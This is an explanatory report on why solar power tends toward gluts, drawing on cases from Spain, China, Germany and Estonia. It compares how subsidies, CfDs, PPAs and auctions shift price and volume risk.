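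Returns over several cycles provide a less direct test. If overbuilding were only bad luck, high investment would not predict low returns. The ship model also separates the two forecasting errors. If owners neglect competition, the amount they are building should predict their returns, and current profits should improve that prediction only if owners also extrapolate demand. *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, a master's thesis from Copenhagen Business School, used a similar approach for container ships. It found support for extrapolation but rejected competition neglect, because the link between investment and returns was not statistically significant. That is weak evidence against competition neglect, since a real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a small sample.

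### From ships and gas plants to solar

Merchant solar has most of the features that make these industries prone to gluts. Many developers sell an identical product, and their plants take years to plan and decades to wear out. Extra capacity may also hurt solar owners more than gas owners because of price cannibalisation.

A glut of solar should also last longer. Shipowners can scrap old ships when earnings are poor or move them to another route. Gas plant owners can save fuel by switching off, and Arango and Larsen list mothballing (temporarily closing plants) among the ways to dampen a cycle. These options are of little use to solar owners. Falling panel costs can also prolong a glut, because newcomers may still profit from building at electricity prices that ruin older owners. The ship model omits this effect because it holds the cost of a new ship constant.

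But many solar owners have never had to forecast the market. A developer with a guaranteed price for 20 years can ignore rivals without making a mistake, so the guarantee explains a boom in such plants better than the developer's judgement does. The ship and gas results apply most directly to merchant projects and to plants whose contracts end early. They may fit panel manufacturing better, since factories that make polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, sell at market prices and take years to build.

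Solar's lead time is also less certain than a ship's. Workers can often install the panels within a year, but permits and grid connections can take much longer, and many projects fail along the way. A developer estimating future competition may therefore predict a glut that never comes by counting every application, or miss most of the competition by counting only projects under construction. American gas developers faced the same problem in 2000, when Seiple and Leitner counted proposals for more than 290 GW. Companies added more than 250 GW of gas capacity between 1999 and 2006, so dismissing most of those proposals as speculation, though natural, would have been a mistake.

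## How do subsidies, deadlines and contracts change what is built?

Under a fixed tariff, often called a feed-in tariff, a solar owner receives a set price for every megawatt-hour. The owner must still forecast output and costs but can ignore market prices and rivals. The government takes over that part of the forecasting when it sets the tariff, and electricity customers or taxpayers pay if its forecast is wrong.

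Suppose the tariff is 50 euros per MWh and the example plant's electricity sells for 20. The plant needs 32.7 euros per MWh to break even, so its owner makes a surplus of 2.9 million euros a year. Customers pay 30 euros per MWh on top of the market price, or 5.1 million a year. If the plant saves fuel worth 20 euros per MWh, it costs the system 12.7 euros per MWh more than it saves, before counting avoided emissions. The plant is a good private investment but may still be system overbuilding.

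Under a fixed tariff, falling electricity prices don't slow construction as they do in a merchant market. If the tariff is too high, developers keep building until they run out of sites or grid connections, or until the government changes the rules. Even a well-judged tariff can soon become too high if building costs fall. The example plant returns 6% at a tariff of 32.7 euros per MWh, but an identical plant built for a quarter less would return about 9% at the same tariff.

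### Spain's boom of 2007 and 2008

*A Cautionary Tale* (Del Río and Mir-Artigues, 2014) reconstructs Spain's solar boom from official data and 18 interviews. In June 2007, the government raised the tariff for plants between 100 kW and 10 MW by 82%. Once developers reached 85% of its 371 MW solar target, the government had a year to introduce a lower tariff. In the meantime, the target did not limit how many plants could claim the higher one.

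Developers reached the threshold almost at once. According to IJGlobal's *The cost of del sol?*, the government announced this in September 2007, which started the 12-month deadline. It also published a draft with much lower support. Installing a plant took six to twelve months, so developers could start after the announcement and still finish before the deadline. Between June and September 2008, they installed nearly 500 MW a month, which was more than the entire target. When the lower tariff took effect at the end of September, Spain had 3,116 MW, over eight times the target.

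The government misjudged what solar would cost. It based the tariff on data from about 100 MW of existing plants, whose owners stood to gain from a high tariff. It aimed for a return of 5% to 9%, but projects in the best locations earned 10% to 15%. Panels had become cheaper, and a strong euro made imported ones cheaper still. Developers also divided large plants into clusters of small ones, which qualified for a higher tariff but cost little more to build than one large plant.

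The more expensive mistake was underestimating how much developers would build. Between 2007 and 2009, support per MWh rose by 8%, from 392 to 425 euros above the market price, but the yearly bill rose from 194 million to 2.6 billion euros. If developers had stopped at 371 MW, the same generous tariff would have cost roughly 0.3 billion euros a year. In 2009, solar received 56% of all support for renewable electricity and produced 12% of that electricity.

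An up-to-date count of registered plants would have helped as much as a better forecast. Regional offices registered most plants and were slow to report them, so the central government apparently did not know how much solar capacity was coming until about April 2008.

It is less certain how much the deadline added to the boom. Two of del Río and Mir-Artigues's interviewees thought the market had overheated before September 2007, with many projects already under way. Returns of 10% to 15% would probably have caused a boom without a deadline, but the deadline concentrated it in one summer.

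### Who paid for Spain's mistake?

The new tariff was around 30% lower, according to IJGlobal's *Setting sun*, and applied to a limited amount of capacity each quarter. Whenever developers filled a quarter's quota, the tariff for the next quarter fell by 2.6%, or about 10% a year if they filled every quota. A rule like this uses developers' response to correct the tariff, so the government does not have to forecast costs. But Spain's tariff fell too slowly. In 2009, developers applied to build 4,400 MW of ground-mounted plants when the quotas had room for about 500 MW. A 2010 decree cut the tariff for new ground-mounted plants by another 45%.

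The government also reduced payments to plants it had already promised to support. It limited the tariff to 25 years, later extended to 28, and capped the output that could earn the tariff each year. For boom-era plants with fixed panels, the cap was equivalent to 1,250 hours at full power. The cap for newer plants in the sunniest zone was 1,753 hours, so an older fixed-panel plant with that output had to sell 29% of its electricity at market prices. Two investors similarly estimated that the cap cut developers' revenue by up to 30%, although they thought few had gone bankrupt. In 2012, the government stopped supporting new plants. Jobs in Spanish solar had already fallen from 41,700 in 2008 to 13,900 in 2009.

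A guaranteed tariff protected owners from low market prices but exposed them to the risk that the government would break its promise and cut the tariff. Each extra plant raised the subsidy bill and made cuts more likely, so a careful developer still had reason to consider how many plants rivals would build.

Italy soon repeated the mistake by passing a law that extended its old tariff to plants that developers finished by the end of 2010 and connected by June 2011. Annual installations jumped from 2.3 GW in 2010 to 9.3 GW in 2011. Germany bought panels on the same world market but avoided such a crisis. Del Río and Mir-Artigues regard a policy's ability to respond quickly as a key reason some tariffs cope with a boom and others fail.

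### China's rush before June 2025

Chinese solar and wind owners used to have guaranteed sales at a fixed price tied to the official price of coal power. In February 2025, a government directive known as Document 136 ended this guarantee for projects completed from 1 June onwards. Patel (2025), in *Only half of Chinese provinces finalise key ‘Document 136’ renewable rules*, reports that new plants sell at market prices and that each province auctions fixed-price contracts for a set amount of new wind and solar. Developers who win no contract must sell on the spot market or find a buyer for a power purchase agreement.

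The auctioned contracts work much like CfDs. At the end of each month, the grid company pays the plant the difference if the average market price was below the auctioned price, or collects the difference from the plant if it was above, according to The Diplomat's *Can Marketization Bring China Closer to Net Zero Emissions* (2025).

Older plants kept better terms than new ones. Fujian province gave existing plants 393 yuan per MWh (about 55 dollars) for all their output and capped that share at 90% for new plants, according to Deep News' *Fujian's "Document No. 136" Officially Released* (2025). In Shandong's first auction, in September 2025, solar developers won contracts at 225 yuan (about 32 dollars), which observers thought too low to finance new plants. The comparison is rough because prices differ between provinces, but it shows why developers wanted to finish in May rather than June.

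Chinese developers had less than four months' notice of the deadline, compared with a year in Spain, but they still added 212 GW of solar in the first half of 2025. Short notice limits how many new projects developers can start, but they can hurry to finish those already under way. After the deadline, many developers had good reason to wait, because only 18 provinces had published their final rules by mid-October.

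Wei (2026), in *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*, an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the official figures for the following year:

| New solar capacity in China | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 212.2 GW | 72.1 GW | −66% |
| July to September | 28.1 GW | 38.8 GW | +38% |
| January to September | 240.3 GW | 110.8 GW | −54% |

### How much of China's fall was only a matter of timing?

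The reform's lasting effect is smaller than the 54% fall suggests, because developers moved some projects from early 2026 to May 2025. Each of these projects raised the 2025 figure and lowered the 2026 figure, but China ends up with the same capacity.

Third-quarter installations help to separate projects that developers finished early from those that were no longer worth building. In the summer of 2025, China installed less partly because developers had just finished some plants ahead of schedule. A year later, that effect had probably mostly faded, and installations were 38% higher. This is good evidence that part of the slump was due to timing.

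But the 38% rise is measured against a very low base. Developers added an average of 36 GW a quarter in the first half of 2026, so the third quarter was only 8% above that average. *China adds 14.1GW solar PV in July as renewables installations rebound* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026) reports 14.1 GW for July, which leaves 24.7 GW for August and September together.

If the reform had changed only when plants were built, installations should have returned to at least their average pace across the rush and the slump. That average was about 61 GW a quarter from January 2025 to September 2026, compared with 39 GW in the latest quarter. Some of the difference is seasonal, because Chinese developers finish many plants in December, but full-year totals avoid that problem. Xinhua's *China's wind and solar power capacity tops 2 billion kW* (2026) implies that solar capacity grew by about 186 GW in the year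 to September 2026, compared with 315 GW in 2025.

Many projects therefore no longer seem worth building at the new prices. Kizhakedath reports that the IEA also blames lower returns and expects China's yearly renewable additions in 2031 to still be 13% below their 2025 level. The exact split between delayed and cancelled projects is unknown because nobody can observe what developers would have built under the old tariff.

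The reform also made wind more attractive relative to solar. The coal-linked tariff had paid both the same price, but in Shandong's auction wind developers won 319 yuan per MWh, 42% more than solar. The energy consultant David Fishman, quoted by Patel, wrote in 2025 that China would be "lucky to see 200GW in a single year again for a long time". This was too pessimistic if he meant wind and solar together, as the context suggests. Based on Xinhua's totals, China added about 119 GW of wind in the year to September 2026, bringing wind and solar additions to just over 300 GW.

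### Who bears which risk?

In selected EU countries, over 70% of the wind and solar capacity added in 2023 and 2024 had some form of public support contract, according to World Commerce Review's *EU power-sector decarbonisation*. EU governments that directly support the price of new renewable power must now use contracts for difference (CfDs) that require payments in both directions, or an equivalent scheme, as *A Market Design Proposal for Decoupling Carbon and Electricity Prices* (2026) explains.

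Contracts differ in who bears price risk (uncertainty about what the electricity will sell for) and volume risk (uncertainty about how much the plant will produce).

| Arrangement | Who loses if solar prices fall? | Who bears the plant's loss in a cloudy year? |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant sale | Owner | Owner |
| Pay-as-produced PPA | Buyer | Owner |
| Ordinary CfD | Government | Owner |
| CfD that stops at negative prices | Government, but owner in negative hours | Owner |
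| Financial CfD | Government | Mostly government |

The government usually passes its gains and losses on to electricity customers or taxpayers.

### Auctions with a fixed volume

Spain set a price for solar power and let developers decide how much to build, so a mistake about the cost of solar led to eight times the planned capacity. An auction avoids this because the government sets the amount and developers compete on price. The government then doesn't have to forecast the cost of solar.

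The government still has to forecast how much solar will be useful. If it buys too much, owners keep their contract price while their electricity sells for very little. Schlecht, Maurer and Hirth (2024), in *Financial contracts for differences*, suggest that governments could commit in advance to buying more when bids are low and less when bids are high. This allows for errors in forecasting cost, but not in forecasting what midday electricity will be worth.

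Auctions also limit only the plants that need a contract, so merchant developers can still add to the total, as they can in China. Winners can usually borrow more cheaply, but bidders may spend money on projects that never get a contract. Shandong required bids for at least 125% of the volume on offer, which ensured that some would lose. Strong competition also encourages the overoptimistic bids described earlier.

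### Private contracts

With PPAs, private buyers decide how much solar to support. A buyer who expects solar's capture price to fall will offer less, which discourages overbuilding. This works only if buyers forecast better than developers. If both underestimate how much rivals will build, the PPA moves the loss to the buyer without preventing the glut.

A PPA lowers the cost of capital for developers who can find a reliable buyer, but many cannot. *Most certainly certain?* (Johanndeiter, Finke and Heuer, 2025) reports that contracts of 15 years or more are becoming more common but the market is still thin. Most buyers are companies, so households rarely benefit directly. Futures contracts are too short to replace PPAs. Some cover delivery five or even ten years ahead, but Schlecht and colleagues put the usual limit at one to three years.

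### Ordinary CfDs

An ordinary CfD compares the agreed price, called the strike price, with the market price in each hour:

$$\text{payment to the plant} = (\text{strike price} - \text{market price}) \times \text{output}$$

Under a contract for difference, the owner receives the strike price for every MWh, just as under a fixed tariff. This removes price risk and so lowers the cost of capital. It also gives the owner no reason to care when the plant produces or how many rivals are building, so only the auction volume prevents overbuilding.

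Johanndeiter and colleagues show that the best bid in a competitive auction for such contracts is the plant's levelised cost. The auction therefore selects the plant that produces the cheapest electricity, even if another plant's electricity would be worth more. Suppose electricity from south-facing panels costs 32.7 euros per MWh and sells for 20 on the market, while electricity from panels facing east and west costs 36 and sells for 28. The south-facing plant wins, although it needs 12.7 euros of support per MWh and the other needs only 8.

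Some governments instead use the average capture price of all solar plants over a year as the reference price. Owners then keep anything they earn above that average, and the best bid becomes

$$\text{levelised cost} + \text{average solar capture price} - \text{own capture price}$$

If the average is 20 euros, the south-facing plant bids 32.7 and the other bids 28, so the more useful plant wins. But owners still don't need to forecast how many others will build, because the government pays more if all solar plants earn less.

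Schlecht and colleagues explain that the yearly average also distorts daily trading. An owner who expects to receive 30 euros of support per MWh will keep producing until the market price falls below −30 euros. If prices are high that year and the owner expects to pay back 30 euros per MWh instead, they will switch off whenever the market price is below 30 euros, wasting electricity that costs almost nothing to produce.

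### Stopping payment at negative prices

Many governments now suspend CfD payments when the market price is negative. Owners then have a reason to switch off, and bidders have to consider how often prices will be negative, which depends partly on how much solar others build. The rule therefore restores some of the deterrent to overbuilding that an ordinary CfD removes.

Schlecht and colleagues object that owners cannot control this risk. Suppose the example plant's owners expect to lose 5% of their output to negative prices and win a contract at 34.4 euros per MWh, which would give them the 6% return they require. If they lose 15% instead, it falls to about 4.7%. Cautious lenders will charge more for that risk, and bidders will ask for higher strike prices.

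In a test on German wind farms, *De-risking renewable energy investments* (Sánchez Canales and Hirth, 2026) found that yearly revenue varied less under a contract for difference (CfD) with a yearly reference price and no payment at negative prices than under an ordinary CfD. This may not hold for solar, because its output is concentrated in the sunny hours when negative prices are most likely.

### Contracts that do not depend on the plant's output

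Schlecht and colleagues propose a "financial CfD". The government pays the owner a fixed sum for each megawatt under contract, and the owner pays the government what a reference plant would have earned on the market, so neither payment depends on how much the owner's plant produces. The reference could be the average of all the country's solar plants or a calculation from weather data.

Suppose the example plant's owner receives 5.56 million euros a year and pays the government what a reference plant of the same size earns in the market, here 3.4 million. If the owner's plant also earns 3.4 million, that revenue covers the payment and the owner keeps the 5.56 million. If solar prices halve, or a cloudy year reduces everyone's output, the plant's market revenue and the payment to the government fall together. If better-placed panels earn 3.8 million, the owner keeps the extra 0.4 million.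 The owner also has a full incentive to switch off when prices are negative.

The remaining risk, called basis risk, is that the plant does worse than the reference. If faults cut its output by 10%, the owner loses 0.34 million euros. If prices triple, so does that loss, because the owner's payment to the government rises with prices.

This contract gives developers a stronger incentive to choose useful designs and locations, but it does not stop them from building too many plants. If rivals build too much, the reference plant earns less, so the owner pays the government less and the glut barely affects the owner's profit. An overly generous fixed payment could make overbuilding worse. Schlecht and colleagues acknowledge that developers would then want as many contracts as possible and, if a plant's capacity determined how many it could have, might add capacity with little regard for what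 it produces. They suggest using the contract mainly to reduce risk rather than as a subsidy.

*Disentangling the Impact of Contracts for Difference on Sequential Electricity Markets* (2026) notes that contracts based on capacity favour plants with high revenue per megawatt, which are not always the plants whose electricity is most valuable per megawatt-hour.

### How much do these contracts lower the cost of capital?

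Sánchez Canales and Hirth used ten years of production data from 63 German onshore wind farms to estimate how a contract for difference (CfD) affects financing costs. In their model, debt costs 1.15% a year and owners' capital costs 10%, and lenders lend only what the project could repay even in its worst year. Most merchant wind farms, which sell at market prices without a CfD, could borrow nothing. With a CfD, they could replace much of the owners' capital with debt, which lowered the levelised cost of electricity by 40 to 70 euros per MWh.

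That saving is probably too large to expect for solar. The model uses wind farm costs and a stricter lending rule than many banks apply, and real merchant projects can often borrow. The first section's comparison of merchant and contracted projects suggests a smaller saving, about 18 euros per MWh for the example solar plant.

Financial CfDs performed about as well as two-sided CfDs, and slightly better when the contract covered the right share of each wind farm's capacity. They did worse when it covered the full capacity. Sánchez Canales and Hirth chose that share using the same data they tested it on, so a government choosing in advance would probably do less well. Hirth also helped to invent the financial CfD. Basis risk may be smaller for solar because solar plants in the same country produce at more similar times than wind farms do.

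Choosing the reference plant also involves a trade-off. Johanndeiter and colleagues simulated wind investment in 36 possible future European power systems. Profits were steadiest when the contract was based on capacity and the reference plant closely resembled the owner's. But the closer the match, the less an owner gains by choosing a more useful design.

Cheaper capital makes more solar worth building, as the midday price curve showed, but part of the saving comes from moving risk to the public. If 10 GW of solar under CfDs produces 17 million MWh a year and the capture price is 10 euros per MWh lower than the government expected, customers or taxpayers pay an extra 170 million euros a year.

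## What happened in power markets where solar grew faster than midday demand?

Spain, Germany and Estonia have all added solar faster than midday demand has grown. In all three, solar now earns roughly half the average electricity price. The effects have differed because most German owners have guaranteed prices, while many Spanish and Estonian owners depend on the market.

### Spain: record building while prices fell

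Spain added 10,105 MW of solar in 2025, more than in any earlier year (Acosta, 2026, *El 'boom' solar pierde fuelle*). About 9,000 MW of this was ground-mounted. Ground-mounted capacity had been 32,157 MW a year earlier (SolareB2B, 2025), so it grew by about 28%. Electricity demand grew by 2.8%, according to the grid operator Red Eléctrica (REE, 2026).

The renewable energy association APPA publishes the prices that solar plants received. These figures come from APPA's *Informe anual 2025 Energías Renovables y Almacenamiento* (2026):

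| Year | Average market price per MWh | Solar capture price per MWh | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34.0 euros | 33.0 euros | 97% |
| 2021 | 111.9 euros | 103.4 euros | 92% |
| 2022 | 167.5 euros | 149.8 euros | 89% |
| 2023 | 87.1 euros | 72.2 euros | 83% |
| 2024 | 63.0 euros | 45.1 euros | 72% |
| 2025 | 65.3 euros | 35.8 euros | 55% |

The capture rate fell every year, but until 2022 soaring gas prices hid the effect. A developer looking at 2022 would have seen solar selling for more than four times the price the example plant needs. In 2025 solar's capture price fell by a fifth even though the average electricity price rose slightly, so a general fall in electricity prices cannot explain it.

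The capture price fell further, to 29.68 euros, in the first half of 2026, according to the Spanish solar industry association UNEF (Arantxa G., *El récord fotovoltaico amenaza su propia rentabilidad*, 2026). UNEF's figures for 2024 and 2025 differ slightly from APPA's. The worst month may have been February, when the capture rate was 9% (Modo Energy, *European solar*) and the average market price was 16.41 euros (REE, *Boletín mensual · Febrero 2026*, 2026), so solar earned about 1.50 euros per MWh.

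Spain had 797 hours with power prices at or below zero in 2025, only slightly more than the roughly 785 implied by APPA's data for 2024. Solar's capture rate fell by 17 percentage points between those years, so counting zero-price hours can miss much of the damage. In 2026 the count passed the 2025 total in early July and reached about 900 by early September.

The number of hours with prices below zero rose from 48 in the first quarter of 2025 to 397 in the first quarter of 2026 (pv magazine, 2026). Solar was the main cause but not the only one. When the price fell to −58.60 euros at midday on 21 February, solar was producing 15.6 GW and demand was 24.6 GW, so other plants must have been offering the rest at very low prices.

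Estimates of Spanish curtailment vary widely because they count different things. APPA reports 2,922 GWh of renewable output that the system could not take in 2025, about 2% of all renewable generation. That figure excludes electricity that went unsold in the auction. Strategic Energy reports that 21% of the solar energy offered in May 2025 went unsold, even though owners asked less than 5 euros per MWh. El Español's *La energía solar ahorra más de 17.000 millones de euros en España* (2026) mentions losses of more than 10% of solar output for the summer of 2026.

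### Is this a bust?

*Worried investors and negative electricity prices* (Euronews, 2026) asks in its headline whether Spain's boom has "really turned 'bust'", and Roca's *¿Se avecina un 'Banco Malo' para la fotovoltaica?* (2026) suggests it may have. Some developers no longer earn enough to cover the debt they took on to build their plants, Roca writes, and UNEF has asked the government for a state-backed credit line. Roca compares the proposal to the "bad bank" that took over Spanish banks' failed property loans in 2012. UNEF wants the loans to carry market terms, but the state would bear the loss if owners defaulted.

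UNEF itself describes the industry as stabilising, with some indicators getting worse. Acosta reports fewer PPAs and more difficulty raising finance. The average Spanish solar PPA price fell 16.6% in a year, to 32.50 euros per MWh at the end of 2025, according to Diari Catalunya's *Prices for major solar electricity contracts in Spain drop to lowest level*. That is just below the 32.7 euros per MWh that even the low-cost example plant needs.

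The example plant would return about 4.9% instead of 6% at the capture price from early 2026, before any curtailment. IRENA's average new Spanish plant needs 44 dollars, or roughly 39 euros, so its owners would have missed their target in 2025 too. These plants are private overbuilding if such prices last and the plants have no contract that pays more.

Construction has not collapsed, however. Acosta expects 2026 to fall short of the record, but the same newspaper reported 5.9 GW of new solar by June. In November, *España bate récords de energía solar y abre nuevas oportunidades* (Carlos T.A., 2026) forecast close to 30 GW for 2024 to 2026 combined, which would make 2026 another record. Some of the disagreement may come from mixing AC and DC capacity. Many of these plants secured their finance before prices were at their worst, so a fall in construction would show up later.

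Higher gas prices also gave owners some relief, though they cannot count on it happening again. According to El Español's *La fotovoltaica, salvada por la campana* (2026), the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz raised gas prices enough to avert a predicted debacle for solar. REE's *Boletín mensual · Julio 2026* (2026) puts the average electricity price in July at 104.75 euros, 50% higher than a year earlier.

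### What did Spanish buyers gain?

UNEF, Spain's solar industry association, estimates that solar saved the country €17.021 billion in the electricity market over 18 months (Arantxa G., 2026, *Energía solar fotovoltaica*). The industry benefits from a large number, and the estimate depends on what prices would have been without solar. As with Brown and Reguant's estimate, much of the saving is money that power plant owners lost.

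Buyers have also had to pay more to keep the grid stable. Since the blackout of April 2025, Red Eléctrica has kept extra gas plants running to control voltage. El Español's *La 'operación reforzada' de Redeia encarece 3.570 millones la factura* (2026) puts the added cost at 3.57 billion euros and the value of the wasted renewable output at 400 million euros. The added cost reduces what buyers gain from low midday prices, though solar is not responsible for all of it.

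In February 2026, solar owners received about 1.50 euros per MWh, while buyers paid a final wholesale price of 42.62 euros, including 24.45 for balancing and grid services. Climática's *Por qué el récord de generación solar no arregla la factura energética* (2026) adds that bills stay high because gas plants still set prices in the busiest hours and Spain has little storage to carry midday electricity into the evening. By July the final price had risen to 122.43 euros, so the protection from expensive gas that Ember had found earlier in the year had weakened considerably.

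### Did Spanish investors misjudge the market or ignore the warnings?

The price level was very hard to predict. On 1 December 2025, electricity futures for the first quarter of 2026 traded at 59.10 euros per MWh, according to APPA. The February bulletin and REE's *Boletín mensual · Marzo 2026* (2026) imply an actual average of about 44 euros, so the futures price was about a third too high a month before the quarter began. The futures price for the third quarter was 60.78 euros, and the actual price in July was 72% higher.

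The falling capture rate was easier to predict. It had dropped for years, and Quintana had warned about it in 2024. Spring capture prices fell from 61 euros in 2023 to 16.8 euros in 2025, and Modo Energy's *What to Expect for Solar in Spring 2026* (2026) predicted in January that the pattern would continue.

Investors probably committed to many of the plants that opened in 2025 back in 2022 or 2023, when solar earned 72 to 150 euros. Like the developers in the cobweb example, they seem to have based their decisions on the price at the time. Anyone who committed money in 2025 had much better information. Some may have gone ahead because they had already paid for land and grid connections, or because they expected batteries and new demand to arrive in time.

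### Germany: low prices, protected owners

Germany's solar capacity rose from 118 to 124.9 GW in the first half of 2026, according to Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems data reported in *German solar PV generation up 10% year-on-year* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). Ground-mounted plants contributed 3.5 GW, and most of the rest came from rooftops and other small or medium-sized systems. Solar output reached a record 43.2 TWh, 10% more than a year earlier.

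Germany's solar capture rate fell from 77% in 2023 to 53% in 2025, close to Spain's 55%. But the average power price was higher in Germany, so solar power sold for an average of 47 euros per MWh there and 36 in Spain. A German plant gets less sun, so it needs a higher price per MWh than a Spanish one, and the price difference does not by itself make it more profitable.

Germany was among several large markets with over 500 hours of negative prices in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Solar delivers where wind and hydro falter*, by Safa Sen of the consultancy Ricardo. Exports did little to help on the sunniest days. On Sunday 5 April 2026, Germany exported 8 to 9 GW overnight, but net exports fell to almost zero at midday. The cables had spare capacity, but Germany's neighbours had their own surplus, and Poland and the Czech Republic were sending electricity to Germany. Sen's firm sells market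 forecasts, but the example fits what Stiewe and colleagues found across 23 price zones.

Spanish solar owners react more to low prices than German owners. Analysts told S&P Global that curtailment in Spain exceeded 5 GW in 81% of negative-price hours, and linked this to the larger share of Spanish plants that sell at market prices or through power purchase agreements (PPAs). Where plants still receive support payments when prices are negative, low curtailment can mean that they are producing surplus electricity and pushing the price down further for other producers.

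Only about 9% of German solar capacity is exposed to market prices, according to S&P Global's *Rise of negatively priced hours points to reshaping of Europe's power markets* (2026). This helps explain why developers have kept building. When the capture price falls by 10 euros per megawatt-hour, the market value of six months' solar output at 2026 levels falls by about 430 million euros. Owners with guaranteed prices lose little of this because the state covers most of the difference. Electricity buyers gain from the lower price, but they also pay for the support through their taxes.

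A German developer with a guaranteed price could have forecast the fall in capture prices perfectly and still been right to build. Low capture prices alone don't prove that a country has built too much solar, but if Germany has, the mistake lies in how much capacity the government chose to support and how slowly it changed the terms.

### Estonia: what does "one and a half times" mean?

Estonia had 42 MW of solar in 2019, according to bne IntelliNews' *Baltic region's largest solar park set to come online in western Estonia*. It added 282 MW in 2023, a record 513 MW in 2024 and only 105 MW in 2025, according to The Voice of Renewables' *Estonia Saw Its Solar Glut Coming Two Years Ago* (2026). The 2025 additions brought the total to about 1,430 MW.

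René Tomera of Elering, the Estonian grid operator, told reporters that the country's solar capacity was nearly one and a half times its summer electricity consumption. Capacity measures power, not energy, so the comparison makes sense only if "consumption" means the power Estonians typically use at one moment in summer. Solar capacity of 1,430 MW would then imply typical summer demand of about 950 MW, which is plausible for a small country.

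If each megawatt produces 1,000 MWh a year, with somewhat under half of it in the three summer months, solar supplies less than a third of Estonia's summer consumption, even though the ratio is one and a half. The surplus comes in a limited number of bright hours. Estonia's ratio is not extreme, since Spain's ground-mounted capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.7 times the demand on that Saturday in February when prices fell so low.

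The average Estonian price in sunny hours was about 46 euros per MWh in 2025, around half the average for the year, according to pv magazine's *Estonia deploys 105 MW of solar in 2025*. This simple average only approximates the capture price. The Voice of Renewables reports 236 hours with prices at or below zero in 2024, but Strategic Energy (2025) gives the same figure for the summer of 2023. Estonian buyers paid less in sunny hours, though cheap Nordic and Baltic electricity would have provided some of that saving anyway.

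Investors reacted quickly. Daily Baltic's *Solar park boom fades as hybrid projects gain ground* (2026) reports that three auctions for the right to build a solar park in the municipality of Lääneranna drew no bidders, and that the council gave up the plan in August 2026. The deputy mayor said developers now prefer data centres, batteries and wind, but was not sure why solar had lost its appeal. The 80% fall in national installations is much stronger evidence than one unwanted site, which might have had problems of its own.

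### Was the Estonian glut forecast before it was built?

Silver Sillak, director of the Estonian Renewable Energy Chamber, warned that Estonia's solar market was "somewhat saturated" and correctly predicted that rapid growth would soon stop. The Voice of Renewables cites this warning as evidence that Estonia foresaw the glut and built the capacity anyway, but Strategic Energy published it in March 2025, after developers had already added the record 513 MW.

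Developers had earlier clues. Argus Media reported that Elering expected to connect 2.7 GW of renewable capacity between 2024 and 2027. Negative prices were already becoming more frequent, but Elering was not worried and saw them as a signal to investors. The pipeline was therefore public before most of it was built, but there seems to have been no clear public forecast of how it would affect solar's income.

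Part of the mistake may have been planning by the year instead of by the hour. Sillak said developers were responding partly to an annual electricity deficit of 40%, caused by falling output from oil shale plants. Solar is poorly suited to filling that gap in winter. The new 244 MW solar park at Risti, in western Estonia, will produce only about 5% of its yearly output in the winter months, according to Baltic News' *Largest solar park in Baltics to open in Lääne County this summer*.

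The boom was partly subsidised. Tomera said that solar developers had received no subsidies for six years, but Sillak listed support from earlier auctions among the causes of growth. About 40% of the fleet was built with some state aid.

Estonian developers largely stopped building once the warning came, so ignoring a forecast was not the main problem. The major exception is the Risti solar park, which its owner, Sunly, opened in November 2026 (Energy Global, *Sunly opens one of the largest solar parks in the Baltics*, 2026). Sunly built it without a subsidy, and its capacity is more than twice the total added in 2025.

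Risti cost 120 million euros, or about 490 euros per kilowatt. If it had the example plant's running costs and required return, and produced the equivalent of 1,000 hours at full power a year, it would need about 48 euros per MWh, slightly more than the sunny-hour price. But its panels turn to follow the sun, which raises total output and shifts more of it to the morning and evening. At 1,200 hours, it would need only about 40 euros. Sunly expects a profit only if the park can sell in the morning and evening, when demand is higher, so it seems to have known about the glut and bet on a different design.

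### Why did European PPA prices rise?

The average price of a European solar PPA rose 2.8% in the second quarter of 2026, to 56.59 euros per MWh, according to *Solar PPA prices buck trends in Q2 2026* (Casey, 2026). It was the first quarterly rise in a year. LevelTen Energy, the PPA marketplace that collected the data, attributed the rise to higher prices in Poland and Germany, where restricted gas supplies had made wholesale electricity more expensive.

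The average European PPA price can rise while PPAs in a country saturated with solar stay cheap, so the higher average did not mean that solar's midday problem had eased. LevelTen found much lower PPA prices where solar had severely depressed the price of its own power, because many projects were competing for buyers who expected low market prices.

Buyers have also become more selective. According to S&P Global, solar without storage or wind made up more than 55% of reported PPA deals in 2025 but only about a third in the first half of 2026, with less than 3 GW under contract. If the weakest projects no longer find a buyer, they drop out of the average price, which then makes the market look stronger than it is. An investor who used 56.59 euros to value a typical solar farm in Spain would greatly overestimate its income.

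### Can batteries absorb the surplus?

Low midday prices hurt solar owners but help anyone who can store electricity until the evening. In Spain in 2025, the average price per megawatt-hour was 27.35 euros at two in the afternoon and 110.52 euros at nine in the evening. A battery that loses 15% of its energy, charged and discharged at those prices, would have earned about 78 euros per megawatt-hour sold, before the cost of the battery. S&P Global reports that the price gap available to batteries in Germany averaged almost 200 euros in the second quarter of 2026.

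Estonian developers are adding batteries to solar parks. In November 2026, the developer Evecon and the investment manager Mirova added a battery to a 77.5 MW park, according to *Estonian solar park energized with 55 MW/250 MWh battery* (2026). The battery can charge at 55 MW, leaving less than a third of the park's full output to sell at midday, and can then supply the evening market for about four and a half hours.

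Spain has been slower to install batteries. UNEF counted only 261 MW of large batteries in September 2026. Charging all at once, they would take less than 2% of the 15.6 GW that solar was producing on 21 February. Homes and businesses have installed more storage behind their meters, but Spain will need far more before midday prices recover noticeably.

Far more batteries may be coming, because Spanish developers already hold permits for 33,031 MW of large ones. If they built them all, the batteries could draw more power than the whole country was using at midday on 21 February. That would help solar owners but could eliminate the price gap that makes batteries profitable. Most of these projects may never be built, so battery investors now have the same forecasting problem that solar investors had a few years ago.

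New demand is just as uncertain. UNEF counts 71.5 GW of grid connections that consumers have obtained or that planners expect by 2030, for data centres, factories, hydrogen plants and storage, compared with Spain's average demand of about 29 GW in 2025. Companies will not use all of those connections, and a solar developer who assumes they will could overestimate midday demand as badly as others underestimated how much their rivals would build.

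## Why did the factories that make solar panels overbuild?

Most solar panels begin as polysilicon, which is highly purified silicon. Manufacturers melt it, grow it into large crystals and slice these into thin wafers. They treat the wafers to make cells, which turn light into electricity, and wire the cells together behind glass to make a panel. Much of this happens in China, which made over 90% of the world's polysilicon and about 98% of its wafers in 2023, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market*.

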